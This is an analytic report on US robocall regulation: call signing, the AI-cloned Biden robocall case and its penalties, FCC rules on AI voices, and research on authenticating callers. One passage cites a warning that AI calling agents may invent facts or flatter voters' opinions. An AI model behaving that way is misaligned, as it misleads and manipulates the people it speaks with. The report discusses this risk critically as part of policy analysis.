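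The honeypot gives strong evidence that the United States still has a serious robocall problem years after it required carriers to sign calls. It is weaker evidence of what the mandate changed, because the researchers began collecting data after the rules took effect and had no earlier period for comparison. The honeypot's unused numbers also miss calls to people whose details scammers have bought, such as those who once asked for an insurance quote. The researchers work for Infobip, which carries calls and messages for businesses and would benefit if people trusted those calls and messages more, but others can check the results using the published dataset.

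### Did the rules cause the changes?

#### Changes around deadlines

The evidence that regulation caused a change is strongest for signing itself, because the number of approved carriers surged before the September 2025 deadline. The number of companies that TransNexus saw signing calls rose in the same months.

Spoofing complaints fell by 30% in 2022, the first full year after large carriers had to sign calls. Do Not Call complaints fell by 28% that year, even though signing does not make telemarketers consult the list. Something that affected all unwanted calls, or people's willingness to report them, therefore probably explains most of the drop in 2022. The divergence between the two kinds of complaint in 2024 is better evidence that signing affected spoofing.

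The data do not show that signing reduced the number of robocalls. The record month for robocalls came 16 months after the first deadline, and telemarketing and scam calls were rising again by 2025. Wang and colleagues treat the 2022 record as a sign that the system disappointed, although they date the mandate to June 2022, which was the deadline for only some small carriers. There might have been even more calls without signing, so the record does not prove that it had no effect. But if signing prevented a large share of illegal calls, the effect should be visible in the totals by now.

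Complaints to the FTC peaked in the 2017 fiscal year, according to Compliance Alliance, almost four years before carriers had to sign calls. That timing is another reason to doubt that signing contributed much to the decline in complaints.

#### Large and small carriers

Large carriers sign far more of their calls than small ones, so comparing them might offer a rough test of whether signing deters robocallers. If it does, fewer robocalls should start on large carriers' networks. TNS argues that bad actors hide among smaller carriers with non-IP networks.

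Robocallers, however, choose their carrier. A caller turned away by a large company can go to a small one, which makes the large company look better without reducing the number of calls. Large carriers also differ from small ones in other ways that could matter, such as their screening software and the effort they put into checking customers. At most, the comparison can show that signing moved some robocallers to other carriers. Signing between the largest carriers stayed at about 85% from 2023 to 2025 while telemarketing and scam calls increased, which is consistent with robocallers switching carriers.

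#### Other countries

Canada required carriers to start signing calls on November 30, 2021, five months after the main American deadline. France adopted the same technology later but enforces it more strictly, and since October 2024 it has required carriers to cut off many calls that fail authentication. The FCC did not propose a similar step for unsigned calls until May 2026. Britain's regulator, Ofcom, decided in February 2024 not to require signing for the time being and relied on other measures, such as having carriers block calls from abroad that display British landline numbers.

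Researchers could in principle use these differences to test whether signing works, but nobody seems to have published comparable counts from before and after the changes. Comparing countries only as they are today would be misleading, because the United States adopted signing early in response to an exceptional number of robocalls. It still has the most, but that does not show that signing failed. The countries also differ in the price of calls, the languages scammers speak and how easily a new company can obtain numbers.

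Canada will soon produce less of the information needed for a comparison. In December 2025, its regulator stopped requiring progress reports from carriers that had already filed at least four and said it would make targeted inquiries instead, according to Mondaq's *CRTC replaces semi-annual STIR/SHAKEN reports with targeted inquiries*.

#### What else changed

The signing rules took effect alongside default call blocking, the Robocall Mitigation Database, faster tracebacks and the FCC's action against the car-warranty campaign. Any of these could have reduced illegal calls or complaints.

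AI tools, by contrast, made it easier to produce convincing recordings and to write the software that places the calls. Signing may have prevented some calls while calls made with these tools replaced them, leaving the total unchanged. Researchers cannot separate these effects using national totals. They would need records of individual calls from before and after each deadline, with the carriers named, and the companies that hold such records treat them as commercial secrets.

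### Two ways to judge the system

The TRACED Act lets the FCC revise or replace the authentication technology after the review it conducts every three years, but does not define what makes the technology effective. In its first review report, sent to Congress in December 2022, the FCC judged STIR/SHAKEN by how well it "effectuates the authentication of caller ID information" and concluded that it was effective by that standard.

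The FCC considered judging the call-signing system by how many illegally spoofed robocalls it prevented, or by how many illegal robocalls of any kind. It rejected both measures because signing is only one part of the effort against robocalls, and most commenters agreed. In a notice published in September 2025, the FCC asked whether to keep the standard from its first report for the second.

INCOMPAS and CCA (2025), which represent competitive phone companies and internet-phone providers, urged the FCC to also look at "real-world impact". They wanted it to require IP links between carriers, which would help their members compete with the largest companies, so a finding that the system worked poorly would have suited them. But other commenters also pointed to weaknesses. Of the 13 parties that filed comments, eight raised the loss of signatures on non-IP networks and five raised improper A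 attestations.

The FCC issued its second report in December 2025, according to STI-GA's *Federal Legislation*, and acknowledged the problem of improper attestations. The agency later cited the report when it warned that such attestations can lead screening software to wrongly block or label calls. Commissioner Olivia Trusty wrote in a statement published with the agency's May 2026 proposals that carriers' inconsistent use of the system had produced "uneven results" that undermine people's trust in verified calls (FCC, 2026).

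The narrower standard is sound because engineers need to know whether authentication is failing or callers are getting around it. If the FCC had judged STIR/SHAKEN by the total number of robocalls, it might have replaced a working system because callers had started renting numbers, which no method of authenticating caller ID would have prevented.

But when the FCC imposed the mandate in 2020, it used a different measure, justifying the cost to carriers by pointing to $13.5 billion a year in harm from illegal calls. It told carriers that the benefit would be less fraud and nuisance, but its later assessment did not examine how much of either the system had prevented. Congress needs that information to decide whether the expense was worthwhile, especially for small carriers.

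The 2022 conclusion was also too favorable by the FCC's own standard. The FCC (2024) later described it as a finding that the system was effective as designed and that its benefits depended on carriers applying the technical standards properly. At the time of the first report, most calls arrived without a valid signature. Even in August 2026, only about a third of the calls in TransNexus' sample arrived with an A-level attestation, and some of those attestations were wrong. The cryptography worked, but for most calls the recipient's carrier still had no reliable assurance about the calling number.

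In September 2026 the FCC proposed a public scorecard that would show consumers how effectively each phone company combats illegal robocalls (Revell, 2026, *FCC proposes Robocall Scorecard to rate how well providers protect consumers*). If the agency publishes comparable figures for every carrier, researchers could track individual companies before and after a rule changes, which they cannot do with the present data.

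## 2024 to 2026: AI-generated voices under the existing law

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters answered a call in which a voice that sounded like President Biden's told them to "save your vote for the November election". Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had written the script and had someone produce it with an AI-generated imitation of Biden's voice. The FCC, the state and a group of voters all brought cases over the calls. These cases show how well laws written for recordings and false numbers work against AI-generated speech, and how pursuing a caller compares with pursuing a carrier.

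### The New Hampshire calls

Kramer arranged the robocalls in three days at very little cost. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), he asked the company Voice Broadcasting on Friday, January 19 to place a batch of calls that Sunday evening. On Saturday morning he emailed his script to an acquaintance, a street magician, who generated the voice on the website of Eleven Labs, a speech software company, and sent back two versions 76 minutes later. Kramer's father paid the magician $150. Kramer had included the word "malarkey" in the script because people associate it with Biden.

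Kramer wanted the caller ID to show a New Hampshire area code so that more people would answer. Because Biden was not on the primary ballot, his supporters were asking people to write in his name, and Kramer searched campaign finance records for someone connected with that effort. He chose the mobile number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party. Voice Broadcasting placed 9,581 calls that displayed it, finishing by 7:12 p.m. With Kramer's permission, the company added a final sentence, the only one not in the imitated voice, telling people to call that number if they wanted no more calls.

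The former chair's phone first rang at about 6:17 p.m. and rang ten more times by eight o'clock. One caller said she had just heard from President Biden and wanted to be taken off the list. The former chair reported the calls to the state attorney general the next morning.

A traceback does not depend on the number displayed, so the calls could be traced even though Kramer had told the magician that spoofing the number made this impossible. The Industry Traceback Group found that Lingo Telecom was the originating carrier for some of the calls. Lingo named Life Corporation as its customer. Life named Voice Broadcasting, which had the same owners and used Life's equipment, and identified Kramer as the client. The FCC had Life's answers by February 7, which was 17 days after the calls and more than two weeks before the magician went to the press and Kramer admitted his role.

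Few scam calls are this easy to trace. Every company in the chain back to Kramer was American, kept records and answered a subpoena, and Kramer had used his own name.

### The A attestation

Lingo gave an A, the highest attestation level, to 3,978 of the calls, but the true number may be higher. Shortly before the FCC proposed to fine Lingo, the company disclosed that it had given an A to 13,235 calls from Life that displayed the former chair's number, more than the 9,581 calls Life had reported in total. The FCC had no time to check the new figure and left it out of the case.

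Lingo first told the FCC that its switch had signed the calls with an A "inadvertently". A month later it said that it had verified the number through its contract with Life. The contract was a one-page form that Lingo had drafted, dated July 2, 2021, two days after the signing deadline. Life had ticked a box certifying that it would identify its customers and that they had a right to the numbers they displayed. Lingo had served Life for 16 years and had researched it in the past, but it checked nothing further before it signed the New Hampshire calls.

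The FCC ruled in its *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024) that a carrier cannot hand its whole duty to a customer with a "generic, blanket, check-the-box" agreement. Lingo had some basis for its defence, because the SHAKEN standard lists a "business agreement" among the ways to establish a customer's right to a number. One commissioner thought Lingo's reliance on the form was not unreasonable, he wrote in a separate statement, because the agency had never required a higher standard. That is a fair complaint about how little warning carriers had, but a form signed in 2021 for every number that Life's customers might ever use could not be evidence about one particular number in 2024.

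The FCC also argued that proper checks would probably have exposed the hoax and prevented the harm, but this is doubtful. Checks on Life would have turned up a real company with a long history. Lingo would have had to ask about the displayed number itself, and if it had merely found no proof that Kramer could use it, the SHAKEN standard would have called for a B. The calls could still have gone through, though the FCC was right that an A made other carriers less likely to block or label them.

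### Reaching the carrier

On February 6, 2024, the FCC ordered Lingo to stop originating illegal robocalls. The same day, it told every American carrier that they could refuse all of Lingo's traffic without risk of liability if Lingo did not act within 48 hours. Lingo replied the next day.

The FCC proposed fining Lingo $2 million, or $1,000 for each of 2,000 calls its staff had verified. That August Lingo settled for $1 million, payable in four instalments over a year. The terms, set out in the FCC's *In the Matter of Lingo Telecom, LLC* (2024), probably matter more than the money. Lingo may now give an A only to calls from numbers it assigned to the caller, which rules out the kind of certification it accepted from Life. Before Lingo sells a business the type of connection Life used, it must collect documents confirming the customer's legal name, address and phone number, and evidence that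 the customer does the work it claims to do. Lingo must also get confirmation that no court or agency has found that the customer broke robocall laws.

Lingo has to collect the same information from each upstream carrier, and ask the Traceback Group whether that carrier has failed to answer a request on time in the past year. It cannot accept cash, gift cards or cryptocurrency as payment for calls. A senior manager must report to the FCC on compliance every year until August 2027. Many of these duties resemble those the FCC proposed in 2026 for all carriers, so Lingo has in effect been testing them. But until the FCC adopts general rules, a customer that dislikes the questions can switch to a carrier with no such settlement.

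Lingo cooperated because it could not do business without other carriers. But pressure on a carrier can only prevent later campaigns, so nothing the FCC did to Lingo could have stopped Kramer's calls. Voice Broadcasting placed all of them in about an hour, far less time than a traceback takes.

### Reaching the caller

Kramer had much less reason to cooperate. The FCC proposed a $6 million fine in May 2024, and he confirmed receiving the notice but offered no defence. The agency finalised the fine in September. It had verified that 3,000 of the calls displayed the false number, set a base fine of $1,000 for each, and doubled the total because the conduct was deliberate, egregious and harmful.

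The FCC fined Kramer for spoofing under the Truth in Caller ID Act, and would have needed a different law if he had displayed his own number. It would have had much the same case if he had hired a human impressionist. The use of AI mattered only as evidence of his intent to deceive and as a further reason for a heavy fine.

He told the Associated Press that he would not pay the fine (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*), and there is no sign that he has paid since. The Justice Department is responsible for collecting such fines but has rarely recovered them.

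New Hampshire prosecutors charged Kramer with 11 felony counts of voter suppression, each carrying up to seven years in prison, and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate. On June 13, 2025, a jury acquitted him on all counts, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). Kramer admitted he was behind the calls and testified that he wanted to warn the public about AI. His lawyers argued that the voter suppression law did not apply because the national Democratic Party had not approved the primary, which made it a meaningless straw poll. They also argued that he had not impersonated a candidate, because the message never gave Biden's name and Biden had not declared himself a candidate in that primary.

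These arguments concerned election law and an unusual primary, not the technology. The verdict did not affect the FCC's finding on spoofing, which rests on a different statute and did not require proof beyond reasonable doubt. The case still shows that a prosecution can fail even after investigators have found the caller. The prosecutors had a confession and a complete record of the calls, but they lost because they had to rely on offences that legislators had written with other conduct in mind.

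The League of Women Voters, its New Hampshire branch and three voters sued Kramer and the three companies in federal court in March 2024. The companies settled. Kramer never appeared, so the court entered a default judgment against him under the Voting Rights Act, the TCPA and two state laws. According to the League, the court awarded damages to the three voters and barred him from running similar campaigns anywhere in the country. The judgment is a weak precedent because a court generally accepts the plaintiffs' account of the facts when a defendant does not appear, and because nobody contested how the TCPA applies to a cloned voice. The League nevertheless called it a "critical precedent". The injunction has more practical value, because a judge can hold Kramer in contempt if he breaks it.

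### The February 2024 ruling

In November 2023, before the New Hampshire calls, the FCC began asking how the TCPA applied to AI. A bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general replied that any AI-generated human voice should count as an "artificial voice", according to State AG Report's *AGs Ask FCC to Answer Their Call to Restrict Use of AI*. The FCC unanimously agreed on February 8, 2024, 18 days after the calls.

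The FCC reasoned that the TCPA restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice", and that software imitating human speech produces an artificial one. This reading also fit the law's purpose. The agency wrote that cloning can convince people that "a trusted person, or someone they care about" wants them to do something they would not otherwise do. It also refused to exempt systems said to do the work of a live agent.

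Under the decision, a call with an AI-generated voice is still legal if the caller follows the consent, identification and opt-out rules for recorded calls. The clinic could use an AI-generated voice to remind patients of appointments if they had agreed to automated calls, and to advertise a new treatment if they had agreed in writing. The FCC overstated the decision when it announced it under the headline "FCC Makes AI-Generated Voices in Robocalls Illegal".

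The ruling made little difference to calls like Kramer's. His message was a recording, so the TCPA already covered it as a "prerecorded" voice, whether a person or a computer had spoken the words. The ruling matters most for speech that software generates during the call. It also gave state attorneys general a stronger legal basis for suing over AI-voice calls, as then-FCC chairwoman Jessica Rosenworcel pointed out.

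The ruling also did not change the exemptions. Under the rules in the FCC's *Political Campaign Robocalls and Robotexts Rules Consumer Guide*, a campaign can play a recording on calls to landlines without consent, so it can also use an AI-generated voice. The advocacy group Public Citizen welcomed the decision but warned in *FCC Bans Deepfake Robocalls But Can't Solve the Larger Problem* that it was not enough to protect elections.

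### What the ruling leaves open

#### Conversational agents

Under the FCC's interpretation, an AI agent that phones people and talks with them uses an artificial voice, however natural it sounds. The TCPA restricts artificial voices separately from autodialers, so the restriction applies even if a human dials. Consent is less clear-cut. A customer who agreed to "prerecorded" calls in 2019 probably expected a short message about a delivery, and may not have agreed to a conversation with software that asks questions and responds to the answers. EPIC told the FCC that interactive calls and cloned voices pose their own dangers and should require explicit consent. It is also unclear what obligations a caller has when software takes over from a human agent partway through a call.

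#### Inbound calls

The TCPA's consent rule applies to whoever makes the call. If a patient calls a clinic and an AI agent answers, the clinic needs no consent, even if the patient never learns that the voice is artificial. But if the agent later calls the patient back, the clinic is the caller and must be able to show that the patient agreed to the return call.

#### A human behind the voice

Software can change a speaker's accent, or make one person sound like another, while the person talks. A human chooses the words in real time, but a computer generates the sound. Such a call uses an artificial voice if "voice" means the sound the listener hears, but not if it means the person speaking. The FCC's stated purpose for its ruling supports the first reading when a scammer imitates a victim's relative, since the victim is deceived in the same way whether a person or a computer chose the words.

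Under the first reading, however, someone who cannot speak and uses a speech generator to phone a friend's mobile would also be using an artificial voice. The friend has probably consented, but a shop or a stranger may not have. The FCC evidently saw this problem, because when it proposed in August 2024 that callers disclose their use of AI, it also proposed to protect people with disabilities from TCPA liability for such calls (Federal Register, 2024). The proposal suggests that the TCPA does not clearly exempt these calls.

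### *McLaughlin v. McKesson*

The FCC issued its decision as a declaratory ruling, which interprets existing law rather than adding a new rule. That let the agency act quickly, but it made the result depend on whether courts accepted the interpretation. By 2024, many judges had concluded that trial courts must follow the FCC's reading of the TCPA, because the Hobbs Act gives federal appeals courts exclusive power to determine the validity of FCC orders.

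The Supreme Court rejected that view on June 20, 2025, in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*. A chiropractic practice had sued McKesson, a healthcare company, over unsolicited fax advertisements. During the case, the FCC decided that the TCPA did not cover faxes received through an online service. The trial court considered itself bound by that decision and removed those recipients from the class. The justices held, six to three, that a trial court must interpret the statute for itself and owes the agency's view only "appropriate respect". Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that Congress had given such questions to the appeals courts alone.

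Under the decision, a company that the FCC considers liable can now ask a trial judge to disagree with the agency, and so can a plaintiff suing a company that the FCC considers exempt. In July 2025, trial judges disagreed about whether text messages are "calls" under the part of the TCPA that lets people sue over do-not-call violations. One in Illinois ruled that they are not, although the FCC had long treated them as calls, and one in Oregon ruled that they are.

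The FCC's ruling on AI voices should survive better than most, at least in ordinary cases. Congress wrote "artificial or prerecorded", so "artificial" has to cover something besides recordings, most obviously computer-generated speech. Judges can reach that conclusion from the text alone. A defendant might reply that Congress in 1991 was thinking of machines that could not hold a conversation, but the statute contains no such limit. The FCC's view will matter more where the text is less clear, such as when a human speaks through software, but judges are now free to ignore it in those cases.

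### AI voices in court

The courts have given little guidance on AI-voice calls. The judgment against Kramer included a TCPA claim, but he did not contest it. Newer suits concern ordinary marketing. One proposed class action in a Texas federal court alleges that a Michigan-based law firm and two affiliates broke federal and Texas law by using AI-generated telemarketing calls to find clients for mass injury lawsuits (summarised in Law360's *Mass Tort Firms Hit With Suit Over AI Solicitation Calls*). As in most TCPA suits, the defendants are identifiable businesses.

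Proving that a voice was artificial may become a bigger obstacle for plaintiffs than the meaning of "artificial". A plaintiff has to offer facts that make it plausible that the voice was not a live human's. In cases about recordings, people have typically described a flat tone, a pause before the message began or a script that continued regardless of what they said. A good conversational agent has none of these signs and can answer questions and be interrupted, so the person called may never suspect anything, and a lawyer who does may have few facts to put in a complaint. The caller's records would show whether the voice was artificial, but a plaintiff generally gets to see them only after the judge has allowed the case to proceed.

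### Club for Growth's petition

On August 31, 2026, the conservative advocacy group Club for Growth asked the FCC to let anyone use artificial and prerecorded voices, including AI-generated ones, for noncommercial political calls to mobile phones without the recipient's consent. Club for Growth and its affiliated committees wanted to use AI agents to reach voters in more languages before the November 3 midterm elections, according to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026).

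The group proposed the same conditions that already apply to noncommercial recorded calls to home lines. A caller could call each number at most three times in 30 days and would have to offer an automated opt-out and keep its own do-not-call list. The call could not cost the recipient anything.

#### The case for the exemption

Club for Growth argued that the current rules "chill important political speech". Its president, David McIntosh, said the FCC should treat such speech as it already treats calls about package deliveries, bank accounts and doctors' appointments (Shepardson, 2026, *Conservative anti-tax group seeks FCC approval for AI robocalls*). The group also objected to the word "robocalls", because a human starts each call before an AI agent conducts the interview.

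The stricter treatment of mobile phones is harder to justify now that few people pay for the calls they receive. The comparison with the exemptions for deliveries and banks is weaker, because those cover messages that a person's own bank or delivery company sends about that person's affairs, while a political group would be calling strangers. Having a human dial the calls does not help the case for an exemption either, since the artificial voice alone triggers the consent rule. Otherwise, Club for Growth would have had little need to ask for an exemption.

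Club for Growth's constitutional argument could also work against it. The political consultants who brought the 2020 Supreme Court case on government debt calls wanted to make automated calls to mobile phones themselves. The Court struck down the debt collectors' exemption for favouring one kind of speech, but left the ban in place for everyone else. A new exemption for political speech would also favour one kind of content, but so do the exemptions for banks and deliveries, and Club for Growth can fairly ask why those are acceptable.

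#### The case against it

FCC commissioner Anna Gomez said that granting the request would bring "chaos and deception so close to Election Day". Public Citizen, Common Cause, the Consumer Federation of America and other groups warned that the calls would enrage recipients. EPIC argued that an unwanted call to a mobile phone is just as disruptive when it is political, that a surge of AI-generated messages would amplify disinformation, and that the calls to be exempted had no workable definition.

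The National Consumer Law Center focused on the proposed limits. Rouzer (2026) pointed out in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms* that the cap of three calls applies to each caller, and a voter may hear from many campaigns, committees and nonprofits. If 20 groups used their full allowance, one phone would ring 60 times in a month. Callers would also have ten days to act on an opt-out, so a voter who objected on October 24 might have had to wait until election day for the calls to stop. This delay matters less than it seems for any single group, which could make only three calls anyway. The main weakness is that a cap on each caller does not limit the number of groups that can call.

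Rouzer also warned that an AI agent may invent facts or flatter voters' existing opinions. A campaign can approve a recording before anyone hears it, but an agent makes up its answers during the call. An agent that gave the wrong polling date could mislead people as effectively as Kramer did, even if no one intended it.

The exemption would not have legalised Kramer's calls, because spoofing with intent to defraud would remain illegal. But it would remove a simpler rule, under which a caller without consent breaks the TCPA whatever the motive. To prove unlawful spoofing, the FCC had to establish what Kramer knew and intended, using his emails and a recorded interview. If political callers no longer needed consent, the authorities would have to prove deception, and the FCC might be unable to act against a group that displayed its own number while playing a misleading message.

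#### The FCC's response

On September 4, the FCC sought comments in its *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026), with a final deadline of October 19. In the same notice, it asked about an unrelated petition from Joe Shields, who wants the FCC to treat a texting system as an autodialer if a "perfunctory human being" only clicks "send". Shepardson mistakenly applied that description to Club for Growth's system. The two petitioners disagree about whether a token human at the start of an automated process should change how the law treats it.

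A spokesman for FCC chairman Brendan Carr, who had voted for the February 2024 ruling as a commissioner, declined to comment at first. The petition was still pending on October 20, according to The Dispute Index, and there was no sign of a decision by early December. The election Club for Growth had in mind has passed, but the exemption it requested would also apply to later ones. If the FCC grants it, opponents may find it harder to overturn than an interpretation of the TCPA, because Congress expressly gave the agency power to exempt calls to mobile phones when the recipient isn't charged.

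## 2024 to 2026: proposals for AI callers and the case for using robocall rules as a model

The February 2024 ruling put AI-generated voices under the FCC's existing consent rule. That August, the FCC proposed also requiring callers to tell people when a voice is AI-generated. Two years later, Club for Growth asked the agency to relax its rules on AI-generated voices.

### What the FCC proposed in August 2024

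The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) defines an AI-generated call as an outbound call that uses machine learning or other "computational technology" to process natural language and produce an artificial or prerecorded voice, or a text. A conversational agent that phones a clinic's patients clearly fits. An older system that converts typed appointment times into speech might fit, but a reminder recorded by a nurse would not. The definition is less clear about a salesperson who uses accent-changing software, because the software produces the sound but not the words.

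The agency asked whether it needed a definition, since the TCPA already covers any "artificial or prerecorded voice". But without one, callers might not know which calls required the new disclosure.

#### Disclosure

When asking for consent to artificial or prerecorded calls, callers would have to explain that these might include AI-generated calls. For marketing calls, which need written consent, the agreement would have to specifically authorise AI-generated content. Callers would also have to state at the beginning of each call that they were using AI. The existing rules require callers using an artificial voice to identify themselves, but not to say what technology they are using.

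Many large companies already hold consents collected under the old wording. The FCC asked whether those consents should stay valid, either indefinitely or for a limited time. If they stayed valid, existing customers would never see the new wording and would have to rely on the announcement at the start of the call. Otherwise, companies might have to ask every customer again, and a company that missed some could be sued over calls that were lawful when it began making them.

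The FCC also asked whether people should be able to refuse AI-generated calls while accepting other recorded ones. A patient might welcome a recorded reminder from the clinic but not want to discuss her health with software. But the agency worried that separate consents would confuse people and might make them opt out several times to stop unwanted calls.

The announcement could be a spoken sentence, a special tone, or an icon on the screen. A spoken sentence works on any phone. An icon would not interrupt the call, but its data would have to reach the recipient's phone, and a non-IP link could remove that data just as it removes a call's signature.

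Callers would also have to disclose AI-generated content in texts, but only in texts sent with an autodialer. *Facebook v. Duguid* narrowed the definition of an autodialer, so the requirement would cover few companies' texts.

The proposal leaves out inbound calls, which the TCPA does not cover, because the FCC did not want to burden ordinary customer service systems. In *Improving Customer Service and Protecting Consumers through Onshoring* (2026), the FCC later asked whether phone, internet and television companies should tell customers who call them when a foreign call centre is handling the call, and let them transfer to someone in the United States. A similar rule could let callers ask for a human instead of an AI agent. But the FCC acknowledged limits on its authority over call centres and focused on companies it already regulates, so such a rule probably would not apply to the clinic.

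#### The exemption for people with disabilities

Some people with speech or hearing disabilities use software to speak for them on the phone. The FCC proposed to exempt their calls from the TCPA's consent and identification rules, whatever technology they used, as long as the calls contained no advertising. It would not ask for proof of disability, because it thought that doing so could invade people's privacy when there was no evidence of abuse.

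The TRACED Act requires any such exemption to address how many calls a person may make. The FCC did not want to set a number, because people with disabilities would then have to count their calls. It argued that the ban on advertising would limit call volume in practice, since the exemption covers only calls in which the person is present and communicating. That is a reasonable answer, because someone holding a conversation cannot place thousands of calls an hour.

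Congress also allows exemptions for calls to mobile phones only if the recipient does not pay, and the FCC has interpreted this to exclude calls that use up the recipient's allowance of minutes. This condition is harder to meet, because a person using a speech generator cannot be expected to know what phone plan a friend has. The agency asked whether it could instead interpret "artificial voice" to not cover these tools. But it had earlier ruled that a telemarketer who plays recorded clips from a "soundboard" needs consent even though a live agent chooses each clip. If human control were enough to exempt a speech generator, telemarketers could make the same argument about their soundboards.

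#### What became of the proposal

The comment period closed on October 25, 2024, and the FCC does not appear to have adopted any of these rules by early December 2026. Under its current rules, the clinic's AI agent must therefore tell patients which clinic is calling, but it doesn't have to tell them that they are talking to software. In October 2025 the FCC proposed relaxing the rule on how calls with artificial or recorded voices identify the caller, according to Kelley Drye's *Look Who's Calling*.

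### Whether existing law is enough

One argument against new rules is that AI-voice calls already require consent and authorities can already punish the worst of them. In 2020, Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman sent robocalls to tens of thousands of people in majority-Black areas, falsely warning that voting by mail could lead to arrest and debt collection. They faced criminal charges and fines of about $5.1 million, which the Associated Press (2026) cites as an example of penalties associated with the TCPA. The consent rule would have applied equally to an AI-generated voice.

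A disclosure rule would mainly bind honest callers, because a fraudster who ignores the consent rule would ignore it too. Disclosure could still be useful when a patient thinks a nurse is on the line. She may reveal more than she would to a machine, and having once agreed to automated calls does not by itself correct her misunderstanding.

Political groups object to consent rules on free speech grounds. According to the Associated Press, David McIntosh of Club for Growth argued that talking to a voter deserves at least as much constitutional protection as a message about a parcel. The group could also object to a compulsory announcement, since the law would then dictate part of a political message. But requiring an announcement would burden campaigns much less than requiring consent, because they could still call everyone they wanted to reach.

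Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told the Associated Press that dropping the consent requirement for political calls could weaken a major deterrent, although some state and federal laws against deception and voter intimidation would still apply. EconoTimes' *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period Closes* reported on October 20, 2026, that the FCC had no plans to issue an order on Club for Growth's petition.

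### Duties on companies that supply voices

The FCC's proposal would apply to the people who place calls, not to the companies that clone voices for them. The TCPA lets the agency set technical standards for systems that "transmit" artificial or prerecorded messages by phone. That authority might cover a company whose AI agents place calls, but it is much harder to apply to a website that only produces a sound file, as Eleven Labs did in the New Hampshire case.

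The FTC has tried to reach suppliers through fraud law. Its Impersonation Rule, which took effect in 2024, prohibits scammers from posing as businesses or government bodies. That year the agency also proposed extending the rule to the impersonation of individuals, such as cloning a grandson's voice to ask for bail money, and linked the proposal to the rise of voice cloning. Then-chair Lina Khan explained in a statement published by the FTC that the extension would let the agency seek civil penalties and refunds for victims in such cases.

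The same proposal would make suppliers liable for providing the "means and instrumentalities" of impersonation. The FTC dropped an earlier version of this provision from the final rule after some commenters objected that it was too broad. The revised version would prohibit supplying goods or services "with knowledge or reason to know" that someone will use them for impersonation fraud, according to the law firm Wiley's *FTC Targets AI and Potentially More in Impersonation Fraud Rulemaking*.

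Liability would depend largely on how courts interpreted "reason to know". A company that advertised a copy of a bank's recorded greeting to anonymous buyers would have good reason to suspect fraud. A general voice-cloning service may have no way to identify a scammer among its many customers, most of whom may be making audiobooks or advertisements. A narrow interpretation would make only openly dishonest companies liable, while a broad one would push every supplier to investigate its customers, including those with harmless purposes.

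The FTC's test would not spell out any checks for voice companies. Carriers have had a similarly open-ended duty to know their customers, and some skipped even basic checks. A more specific rule could require a voice company to confirm each customer's identity, as Lingo must now do for certain business customers, and to get permission from the person whose voice it copies. The company could ask that person to read a random sentence aloud and compare the recording with the voice sample. A scammer with a stolen clip would find this check harder to pass than a tick box.

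In September 2026, the FTC (2026) asked whether to update its impersonation rule to address platforms' role in promoting impersonation scams. It still described the rule as covering the impersonation of governments and businesses, which suggests it had not adopted the extension to individuals. In October, the agency said it had secured more than $80 million for consumers since the rule took effect and taken down 19 websites that impersonated the FTC itself, according to Newsroom America's *FTC Removes 19 Imposter Websites and Secures Over $80 Million* (2026). By comparison, people reported losing $1.1 billion to phone fraud in 2025 alone. The $80 million total also does not show how many of the cases involved phone calls or AI.

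Congress seems unlikely to settle these questions soon. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that members had not agreed on how to regulate AI and that President Trump remained opposed to regulation. The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, would require AI-powered web crawlers to disclose their identity and purpose when they visit websites, according to MediaPost's *Bipartisan Bill Targets AI Stealth Bots* (2026). The bill does not cover phone calls, but the same principle could apply to AI callers, which also contact strangers who cannot easily tell who sent them.

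### Checking the voice instead of the number

Authenticating caller ID does nothing about a deceptive voice on a call from a genuine number. The FCC's *Improving Verification and Presentation of Caller Identification Information* (2025) says that STIR/SHAKEN can help people identify a spoofed number but "does not let them know who is calling". Engineers have therefore looked for ways to examine the conversation itself.

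#### Detecting scams during a call

In its 2024 notice, the FCC asked about software that analyses calls as they happen. Google was testing a system that ran a small AI model on the phone, listened for patterns typical of scams and warned the user. Microsoft offered phone companies a service that analysed calls on the network. Both looked for signs of fraud, so in principle they could catch human scammers as well as AI ones.

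Software that only detects AI voices would be less useful because it would miss human scammers and flag the clinic's legitimate reminder. If five out of 100 AI-voice calls were scams, flagging every call would produce 95 false alarms. The FCC was also concerned that detection tools might block people with disabilities who speak through software.

Call analysis also threatens privacy. An AI model that runs on the phone can keep the conversation there, but a network service may expose it to another company. The FCC asked whether it should require consent from everyone on the call, but noted that scammers could then block the analysis by refusing. It also described an alternative, which was to bar the software from recording calls, keeping transcripts, sharing what people said or using the analysis for anything except a warning. Those limits would protect honest callers without letting scammers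 block the analysis. Federal and state wiretapping laws would still apply, and some states require everyone on a call to agree before anyone intercepts it.

#### Marking human speech

A company called OriginStory took the opposite approach and tried to authenticate human speech. According to the FCC, it was developing a way to confirm at the moment of recording that a voice came from a human, and then to embed a watermark or signature in the sound. The listener's phone could check for this mark, which a cloned voice would not have.

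Such a system would have the same problem as early call signing. Until most people's phones added the mark, most human callers would lack it too, so a missing mark would be weak evidence that a caller was an AI. The mark also would not identify the speaker, and a human scammer would pass the test.

#### Proving who is calling

*CALLSHIELD* (Rabhi, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) addresses identity more directly, with a system that hides authentication messages in the sound of a live call. A bank and its customer would first agree on a secret key, perhaps when the customer opened an account. During a call, their devices would exchange four short messages. The customer's device would issue a challenge, and the caller's device would use the key to calculate the response. A scammer could imitate the bank's voice and display its number, but could not produce the correct response without the key.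 Replaying an earlier call should not work either, because the old response would not match the new challenge.

The software hides one bit in every 40 milliseconds of speech, or 25 bits a second. In tests on clean speech it recovered 98% of the bits, but only 67% of messages arrived without error. Error correction and repeated transmission raised the overall success rate to 99.2% and kept it above 95% under common distortions, and no attacker without the key passed the test.

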